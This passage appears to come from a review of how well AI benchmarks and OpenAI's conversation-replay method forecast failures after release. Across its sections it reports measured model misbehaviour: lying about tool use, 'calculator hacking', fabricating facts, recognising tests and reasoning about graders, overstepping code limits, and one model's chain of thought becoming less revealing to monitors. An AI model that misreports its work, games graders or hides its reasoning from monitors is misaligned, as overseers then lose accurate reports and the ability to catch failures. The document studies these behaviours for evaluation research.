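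These calculations also assume that the six models are independent, but models from one developer rarely are. Successive versions often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. If the six were three pairs of near-identical models, the evaluator would have closer to three observations. With three, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six.

Release date is a simpler explanation for the correlation in this example, because the benchmark ranks the models in exactly the order of their release, newest first. A list of release dates would have the same rank correlation with failures, 0.886, so that figure can't show that the benchmark adds any information beyond release date. Only the forecasts of how far the failure rate would move gave any sign that it does.

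### A competition with a hidden test

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on a competition's public leaderboard with later scores on hidden tasks. The competition used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of maintenance tasks for industrial equipment such as chillers. All teams used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track, they changed the prompts that produced a plan, and in the execution track they changed the code that carried out a fixed plan. The public and hidden phases each had 11 tasks. The organisers ran each team's best public submission on the hidden set, which gave 20 results for planning and 13 for execution.

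For execution, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. The public leader fell from 72.73% on the public set to 45.45% on the hidden set, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which shares its lead author with the competition paper, gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. The public scores did not detectably predict the hidden ranking, but with 13 teams a moderate positive relationship remains possible.

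Planning scores partly carried over. The competition paper reports two correlations for this track, 0.69 and 0.62, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* quotes only the higher one. The 0.69 covers all 20 planning teams. The 0.62 almost certainly covers only the 11 teams that received a final ranking across both tracks. The paper doesn't state a sample size for that analysis, but it reports a p-value of 0.04, which is what a correlation of 0.62 produces with 11 teams. With 20 teams, the p-value would be below 0.01. The difference between the two correlations hardly matters, because their approximate 95% intervals are wide and overlap almost entirely (0.36 to 0.87 for the 20 teams and 0.03 to 0.89 for the 11).

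The small number of tasks probably explains much of the poor result for execution. With 11 pass-or-fail tasks, each is worth about 9 points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. An agent that succeeds on 54% of such tasks in the long run would typically score about 15 points above or below that on a random set of 11. Choosing each team's best public submission makes this worse, because the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck. The teams also used the same model and plan, so the real differences between their systems may have been small.

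A stable average score doesn't show that using a test will lead people to choose the right system. On the hidden tasks, the average fell by 11.3 points in planning, where the ranking partly held, but by only 1.4 points in execution, where the ranking did not hold.

The competition's hidden test shows whether a score carries over to similar questions, which is an easier requirement than predicting failures in deployment. The hidden tasks came from the same question bank as the public ones, and some were close variants. For example, one public task was to summarize a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart covered the first week of that month. No one ran the agents in a plant and counted their mistakes.

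In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, used a criterion closer to real work. It asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, so the pass rate can't be read as the share of usable code. The agents might have produced acceptable work if they could have revised their code in response to comments, as a human contributor would. The benchmark could still rank agents correctly if maintainers rejected a similar share of each agent's passing code.

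### Three tests of transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their results transfer to new conditions. It sets out three tests.

The easiest check is to split an existing benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in each part, and see whether both parts produce the same ranking. Failing this check is a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that the benchmark predicts deployment failures, because both parts come from the same source.

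A harder test is to rank the agents on all but one type of task, then check whether the ranking holds on the type left out. AssetOpsBench has six types, including tasks on chillers, compressors and hydraulic pumps. An operator who wants to use an agent on pumps could learn whether the ranking on the other five types predicts the ranking on pumps.

In the hardest test, the evaluator changes the wording but keeps the task the same, for example by paraphrasing the request, renaming a machine, expressing a date range differently or adding irrelevant details. An agent that has really solved the task should do equally well on both versions. On the maintenance benchmark PHMForge, vague requests in the style of a plant operator reduced the success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%, but this doesn't show whether the wording would change how the agents rank.

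The paper also lists results that would count against its position. One is a correlation of 0.85 or higher between the original ranking and the ranking under new conditions on at least two of the three tests, because existing rankings would then transfer well enough to make the proposal unnecessary. Another is the top three agents dropping out of the top five in fewer than 10% of the random splits, because the choice of agent would then rarely change.

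Publishing these thresholds in advance is good practice, but the first one favours the paper's position. Small, noisy studies tend to produce low correlations, so a weak experiment could appear to support the claim that rankings don't transfer. For example, the paper cites the execution result of −0.13 as partial support for its first condition, but the confidence interval is so wide that the result could be mostly noise. A fairer rule would require the whole interval to lie below 0.85.

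The proposed ranking score is also unfinished. It starts with an agent's average result and subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven performance across tasks, but the paper doesn't set the size of the penalties. Its authors admit that they have not run the experiment, that their 14 supporting studies are unpublished reports, and that they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in deployed systems. They suggest using outcomes such as how often operators override the agent and how many false alarms it raises. An evaluator who has these records could skip the intermediate tests and compare benchmark results with the records directly.

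### Confounding by general capability

In the six-model example, release date is a confounder, a third factor that explains the relationship between a benchmark and a failure. The most common confounder is general capability. More capable models tend to do better on almost every test and may also make fewer mistakes in use, so a benchmark can predict a failure well without measuring anything specific to that failure.

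In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with it. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Such a benchmark may still predict failures, since greater capability may reduce some of them, but an evaluator who already has a capability score may gain nothing by running it.

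A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the confounder. If b is the benchmark, f the freedom from failure in use and c the capability score, it is:

r(b, f given c) = (r(b,f) − r(b,c) × r(f,c)) / √((1 − r(b,c)²) × (1 − r(f,c)²))

Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.80 with freedom from failure, and capability has a correlation of 0.90 with the benchmark and 0.85 with freedom from failure. After controlling for capability, the correlation between the benchmark and freedom from failure is only 0.15, so nearly all of the benchmark's apparent predictive power came from capability.

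In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran this kind of check on tests of commonsense reasoning. They scored 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known benchmarks and on revised versions of them. They then compared these results with the models' results on eight other language tasks, such as understanding indirect requests and predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do. They used three tests of grammar, mathematics and science as controls.

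Some simple correlations were high. WinoGrande, a benchmark in which models work out what a pronoun refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the task about mistaken beliefs. But no correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for model size, model family and the other tests. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but it gives no good reason to think that the benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability.

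A second analysis was more favourable. Gevers and Daelemans trained a forecasting rule on five model families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each family had been the test case. For the task about mistaken beliefs, a rule using size and the control tests had an R² of about −0.28, worse than guessing the average. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For a task about physically plausible events, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Other tasks showed smaller or inconsistent gains, and the forecasts for sarcasm and for one test of social reasoning stayed worse than guessing the average. The benchmarks therefore seem to help with a few tasks, but six families are too few to be confident of this.

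The results also matter for choosing models, because the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on another task shared about one model on average, at best. Benchmarks did not reliably predict results on tasks that matched the subject they were meant to test, and the revised versions predicted no better overall than the originals. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, predicted results on the task about mistaken beliefs much less well than WinoGrande did, with a correlation of 0.35. Correcting a benchmark's flaws can therefore make it a better test without improving its predictions. However, all eight outcomes were tests, some with as few as 31 items, and none was a failure in deployment.

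In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. The data came from one leaderboard on one day in July 2026 and included 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The study held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The next table shows how much of the variation each forecast explained.

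| Information used in the forecast | R² on held-out economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.46 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three underlying factors from the other benchmarks | 0.81 |

A single average provided most of the predictive accuracy. Separating ability into three factors reduced the error slightly, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. But the improvement appeared only with linear forecasting methods. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the three factors increased the error. They also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic work.

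Release date mattered here too, accounting for about half of the variation in the leading factor behind the scores. Zhu recommends comparing models released around the same time, which removes most of this trend. The study had no data on performance in actual jobs. Because it left the other economic benchmarks among the 11 predictors, it also can't show what the economic benchmarks add as a group.

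Both studies used a stricter baseline than a raw correlation, and an evaluator predicting a deployment failure should do the same. The evaluator should compare at least three forecasts for the held-out model: one based on the previous failure rate, one that adds a general capability score, and one that also adds the benchmark score. Only an improvement from the second forecast to the third is evidence that the benchmark helps predict the failure.

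### Restricted range and related models

While confounding can make a benchmark look better than it is, comparing only models with similar scores (restricted range) can make it look worse, because small random differences then decide the order. In the six-model example, the correlation is 0.886 overall but only 0.5 among the three newest models, and half of all possible orders of three models would give a correlation at least that high.

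If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is constant, the expected correlation is:

restricted r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation across the full range, and u is the spread of scores in the restricted group divided by the full spread. Halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.7 to 0.44.

A developer who blocks every model that scores badly will only see deployment failures from models that scored well. The benchmark may then show no relationship with failures, even if using it kept dangerous models from being released. An evaluator can recover some of the missing range of scores by including older models and models from other developers. Because these also differ in capability and age, the evaluator should report the result both across all models and within a single generation.

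Counting related models as separate observations creates false confidence. Zhu's leaderboard listed the same base model several times under different reasoning settings. Reducing the 96 configurations to 89 distinct models hardly changed the gain from the three factors, but distinct models from one company can still resemble one another. Holding out a whole model family, as Gevers and Daelemans did, is a harder and more informative test than holding out one model while related models remain in the data.

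### When the proxy and the outcome share a source

Criterion contamination occurs when something other than the failure influences both the proxy and the measured outcome. In hiring, for example, if supervisors see a new employee's test score before rating the employee's work, the score may influence the rating and make the test appear to predict performance even if it doesn't.

In AI evaluation, using the same grader for the benchmark and for deployment makes this mistake easy. Suppose one language model grades both the benchmark answers and the production conversations, and it is too lenient towards a confident style. A confident model will then appear safe in both places, and the two measurements will agree because they contain the same error. User approval can have the same effect. If OpenAI had compared the approval ratings from its GPT-4o trial with those after release, the two might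 have agreed closely while the model was flattering people in both periods.

Contamination can also come from how people look for failures. If a model does badly on a benchmark, its developer may monitor it more closely and so find more failures. The benchmark then seems more predictive than it is, because some of the failures were found only through the extra monitoring. If the developer instead responds to the bad score by adding safeguards, the failure rate falls and a useful warning looks like a false alarm.

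The people who label deployment failures should not know the benchmark results, and they should look equally hard for failures in every model. They should also use a different grader from the benchmark's, or check a sample by hand. The evaluator should record any safeguards added between the test and the release and, where possible, rerun the benchmark on the final system.

The overlap can also be arithmetical, as when an evaluator checks scores on half of a test against scores on the whole test, which include that half. Even if the two halves were uncorrelated and equally variable, each would have a correlation of 0.71 with the total.

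### When rankings survive and scores do not

There is good evidence that rankings can be more robust than the AssetOpsBench result suggests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a small part of a benchmark could replace the whole, using eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and more than 70 model configurations. It predicted results for agents new to the data, including ones that used an unfamiliar scaffold or appeared later.

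With the best methods of choosing tasks, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five kinds of trial. Predictions of the actual scores were much less stable, with an R² of 0.90 in the easiest trial but only 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 for random groups of new agents. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero while the rank correlation remained above 0.90. This can happen because a change that makes tasks harder for every agent can shift all the scores without changing the ranking.

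One simple method was to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, because tasks that almost all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still gave reliable rankings. It would be a poor rule for estimating a failure rate, because it discards the easiest and hardest tasks.

Ndzomga's study compared scores on the selected tasks with the full benchmark score, which includes those same tasks. Some of the agreement comes from this overlap, although correlations above 0.90 are higher than overlap alone would usually produce. The study supports using a shorter benchmark to rank agents, but it doesn't show that either the short or the full version predicts what happens after release.

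*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about some of the same leaderboard data. It estimated how consistent rankings would be on new tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, whose ranking also has to hold when the scaffold changes. The two studies are compatible, because Ndzomga ranked complete agents. A buyer can use such a ranking to choose between finished products, but the best product's model may not come first in the buyer's own software.

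Hardy and colleagues also calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds. Scores were also less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which is consistent with Ndzomga's result and matters to anyone who sets a pass mark.

They then checked their estimates of model ability against four benchmarks they had left out of the analysis. The average Kendall's τ was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the original scores. Each comparison used between 6 and 20 models. In the smallest comparison, τ was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.98. Narrowing an interval like that requires more independent models rather than more benchmark questions.

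## Replaying real conversations with a new model

In deployment simulation, OpenAI replays old user conversations with an unreleased model. The share of the model's replies that contain a failure is the forecast of the failure rate after release. This avoids a step that the benchmarks in the previous section required. Their tasks were written or selected for a test, so an evaluator still had to translate a score into a failure rate in use.

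### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps. OpenAI first draws user messages at random from recent conversations, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen. Common requests therefore appear more often in the sample than unusual ones, as they do in real use. For each message, OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that point, including the old model's earlier replies, and discards the rest.

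The new model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product and its tools. The replay stops there, without simulating the user's next message.

In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet, and OpenAI adds any important ones to its list. OpenAI then freezes the grader's instructions for recognising each failure and counts the replies the grader flags. If it flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Without the freeze, someone could later reword the instructions and move the observed rate towards the forecast without any change in the model's behaviour.

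In the last step, after release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model. OpenAI then checks whether the list of failures was complete, whether each failure became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones.

### The GPT-5 experiments

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. They had no earlier conversations from which to forecast GPT-5, so they made forecasts only for the other three models.

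For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine are signs of misalignment (behaviour the developer didn't intend), such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most of these nine refine categories from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post in which three of the same researchers presented an earlier form of the method. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. When checking for misalignment, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning written out before the answer.

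The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One is the previous model's rate for each failure. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail, which OpenAI already uses in release decisions. To turn a score on these prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each of nine kinds of forbidden content:

log(rate in use) = a × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + b

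Only three earlier models were available to estimate a and b, so the line can be far off. For example, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing was 0.0%, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000. A method can therefore predict rates better than this baseline without being very accurate.

### Forecasts revised after release

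OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in its main analysis after the model's release, though it calls them "pre-registered". The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they call the forecasts "outcome-blinded" rather than pre-release.

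After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the baselines, and both corrections made the new method look worse. One made Challenging Prompts a stronger baseline. The other raised GPT-5.2's recorded rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000.

| Version of the forecasts | More accurate than the previous rate | More accurate than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
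| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 failures (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 failures (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcome-blinded | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrected baselines | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values are for the average advantage across all the failures, not the number of wins. No version's average advantage over the previous rate was larger than chance could explain. The corrected p-value against Challenging Prompts is just below the usual 0.05 cut-off, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

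Blinding prevents researchers from adjusting a forecast to fit the result. But someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts of 6 March, and those did not clearly beat either baseline.

### Whether a failure will rise or fall

The method did better at forecasting the direction of change. The next table shows how often each method got the direction right in 27 cases, covering the nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases.

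| Size of the actual change | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation's lead over the baseline, 12 of 13 correct against 7 of 13, is less decisive than it looks. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so the baseline could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10. Of the original 13 cases, nine are retrospective. The other four come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the simulation got all four right.

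Judging the method on large changes is also impractical, because before release a developer knows only the forecast size of a change, not its actual size. In the rates that Williams and colleagues published, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. When it forecast a smaller change, it got the direction right in 10 of 15 cases. The forecast direction therefore deserves some trust when the forecast change is large, but it is only modestly better than a coin toss when the change is small.

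### Forecasting the rate itself

The individual GPT-5.4 forecasts are more informative than the overall correlation of 0.91 discussed earlier. These are some of the best and worst forecasts from the corrected results of Williams and colleagues, given per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
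| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, because this failure became three times as common and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5% of the actual value. But replies that encourage emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, and the simulation did not predict this increase.

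Calculator hacking was the worst miss. In this failure, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues measure errors by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

35.2 / 1.7 = 20.7, or about 21 times

The forecast implied 17 cases per million replies, but there were 352. The previous model's rate, 110 per million, was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2. The forecast was below the old rate, so it predicted a fall, but the failure rate more than tripled.

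This one failure largely explains why the method lost to the previous rate on average. The statistical test scores a forecast rate p against K failures in N replies:

score = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Lower scores are better. Under this rule, an error of a factor of two adds about 100 times as much to the score for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times, so the common failures dominate the average. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would score about the same, but an evaluator can't know in advance which failure to leave out.

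The forecasts were also too low for 12 of the 20 failures, including 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. Dividing the larger rate by the smaller treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but underestimates are usually worse for safety. A developer with a maximum tolerable failure rate therefore has reason to want a forecast well below it.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with a third measurement, made after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to openings from its own conversations. They write this as 5.4 → 5.4, and the original forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2, as 5.4 → 5.2. The two ratios multiply to give the total error:

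forecast / observed = (rate in 5.4 → 5.2 / rate in 5.4 → 5.4) × (rate in 5.4 → 5.4 / observed rate)

The model is the same in both ratios. Only the source of the conversations changes in the first, and only the environment changes in the second. If the forecast is 10, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 20, and the observed rate is 40, then the old conversations and the artificial environment have each halved the estimate. If the observed rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

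For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the old conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since addressed this, but the paper includes no new forecasts to show how much it helped.

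This result also bears on whether it is safe to replay only one reply. The openings in 5.4 → 5.4 contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while those in 5.4 → 5.2 contain GPT-5.2's replies and the reactions to those. The factor of 2.5 therefore includes the effect of a different model having shaped the conversation so far. This is reassuring for successive models that behave much alike, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose manner changes abruptly, as GPT-4o's did when it became sycophantic.

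An evaluator can't make this measurement before release, because the new model has no conversations yet, but they can replay the old model on its own conversations and compare the result with its known rate. GPT-5.2's replayed rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. Correcting GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the observed 63.4. But the same method lowers the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the observed 110.2. Across the nine kinds of forbidden content with published figures, it improves four forecasts, worsens three and hardly affects two. The check can therefore show that a simulation is unreliable, but it doesn't reliably correct the forecast.

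The weeks from which conversations are sampled matter too. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, then found that the rate of a typical failure varied more between weeks under the same model than between successive models. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. They now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

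### Searching for failures nobody has defined

A large sample of a model's ordinary replies might reveal a failure that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it in a simulation made before that release. OpenAI describes the method as having "helped surface novel forms of misalignment before release". In the published experiments, though, the method caught only one new failure, which was fairly common, and caught it retrospectively. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of failure, so the researchers could not use that release to check whether the simulation would have caught one.

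Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for the audit to detect it. They assumed that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds, each at least this common, the chance of missing one or more is at most 5%.

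The assumption that the audit recognises every such failure is doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of the grader that checks the company's internal coding agents. Researchers removed the description of a known failure from the grader's instructions and checked whether it still detected examples. The grader rated 95% of the serious examples at severity 2 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave fewer than half of them the severity of 3 that they deserved. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so a new failure could be flagged and still go unread.

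### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Replayed conversations should give it few clues, since they come from real use. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking it to classify each as a test or real use. They also searched the chains of thought for explicit remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model. The table gives their results.

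| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions being tested for alignment | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
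| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On each of the conventional tests, including two private OpenAI ones, the classifier recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

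These results are strong, but they come from an easier case than a real forecast. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model has to continue another model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. More capable models might also detect clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

Replay addresses the problem of models recognising tests, which has grown since. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But Apollo warned that these rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, according to the AI publication Transformer.

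### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. An evaluator can rarely restore all those systems to their earlier state, and can't run an unreleased model on the live ones because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

To solve this, OpenAI has a second language model invent the tools' responses. This tool simulator can consult the original conversation, so that when the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same response. The simulator also has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

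Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic tool simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the extra resources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

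A better judge might still tell the two apart, and the judge used here was the same model that simulated the tool responses. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. The original conversation also helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, which may well be when a new kind of failure starts.

Failure rates are better evidence than the judge's guesses. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misalignment were close to those in real use ("just about" within the margin of error, according to OpenAI), so the simulation can reproduce the rates of a model already in use. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5's internal use, but no observed rates to compare them with.

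OpenAI has used these simulations in several releases. It reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on internal coding tasks, although nearly all failures were minor. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Both models had severity 3 failures in 0.01% of cases and no severity 4 failures. OpenAI later found in agentic coding tests that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

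OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a grader that relies on this reasoning would raise fewer flags even if the model behaved no better. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned, so part of the improvement is probably real, but the flag counts can't show how much.

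### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to let their chats be published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

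Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for distinguishing common failures from rare ones, but provides weak support for choosing between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each failure, they ranked the models by its rate on WildChat and again by its rate in deployment. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, so the public data captured some differences between models. They also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in deployment, even though the old conversations came from models that didn't have this failure. But individual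 forecasts could be far off, and the margin of error needed to include 95% of them is a factor of about 11 in either direction.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six failures most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other failures. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all kinds of misalignment, and a few extreme cases may have inflated it. In a separate statistical test, the agent-related forecasts were also significantly worse. This makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

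Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Outside evaluators checking for deception should therefore expect some failures to be much harder to measure.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misalignment, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, and newer models tended to do better on both measures. They suggest that both tests may be measuring general quality. They also acknowledge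 that their OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI grader hardly changed the ranking, but the two graders could share a bias.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model is often better placed than these outsiders because it has its own conversation logs. If its users have agreed to this, it can replay those conversations with each new model it considers.

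### Conversations missing from the sample

The ChatGPT experiments left out business customers, API traffic, Codex, employees' conversations, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they find most sensitive. If so, the observed rates of failures such as help with self-harm may be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole. Comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't reveal this, because both leave out the same traffic.

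Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, nobody in last month's logs will have asked it to send one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. An evaluator preparing for such a change has to write new test cases or watch people use the feature.

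The researchers replayed only one reply per conversation. They report that preliminary experiments with several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but they give no figures. Their rates are all per reply, so the rates can't show how many conversations go wrong or whether a harm builds up as the user responds to the new model. The sample is also too small to estimate the rarest failures, which need other methods.

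### The same grader on both sides

OpenAI uses the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, which is a case of criterion contamination. An accurate forecast therefore predicts the grader's flags rather than true failures.

A grader that makes the same mistakes on simulated and real conversations can make a poor forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 20 in real use, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 10. If the grader also wrongly flags 10 good replies per 100,000 in both, the measured rates become 12 and 30, and the forecast appears to be too low by a factor of only 2.5.

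The GPT-5.5 system card describes an example of grader error. GPT-5.5 seemed to have become worse on difficult prompts about hate, with 86.8% of its replies graded acceptable compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow but the grader had marked as failures. If a grader made this mistake on both simulated and real traffic, the simulation could forecast the measured failure rate very accurately, even though the failures it counted were harmless translations.

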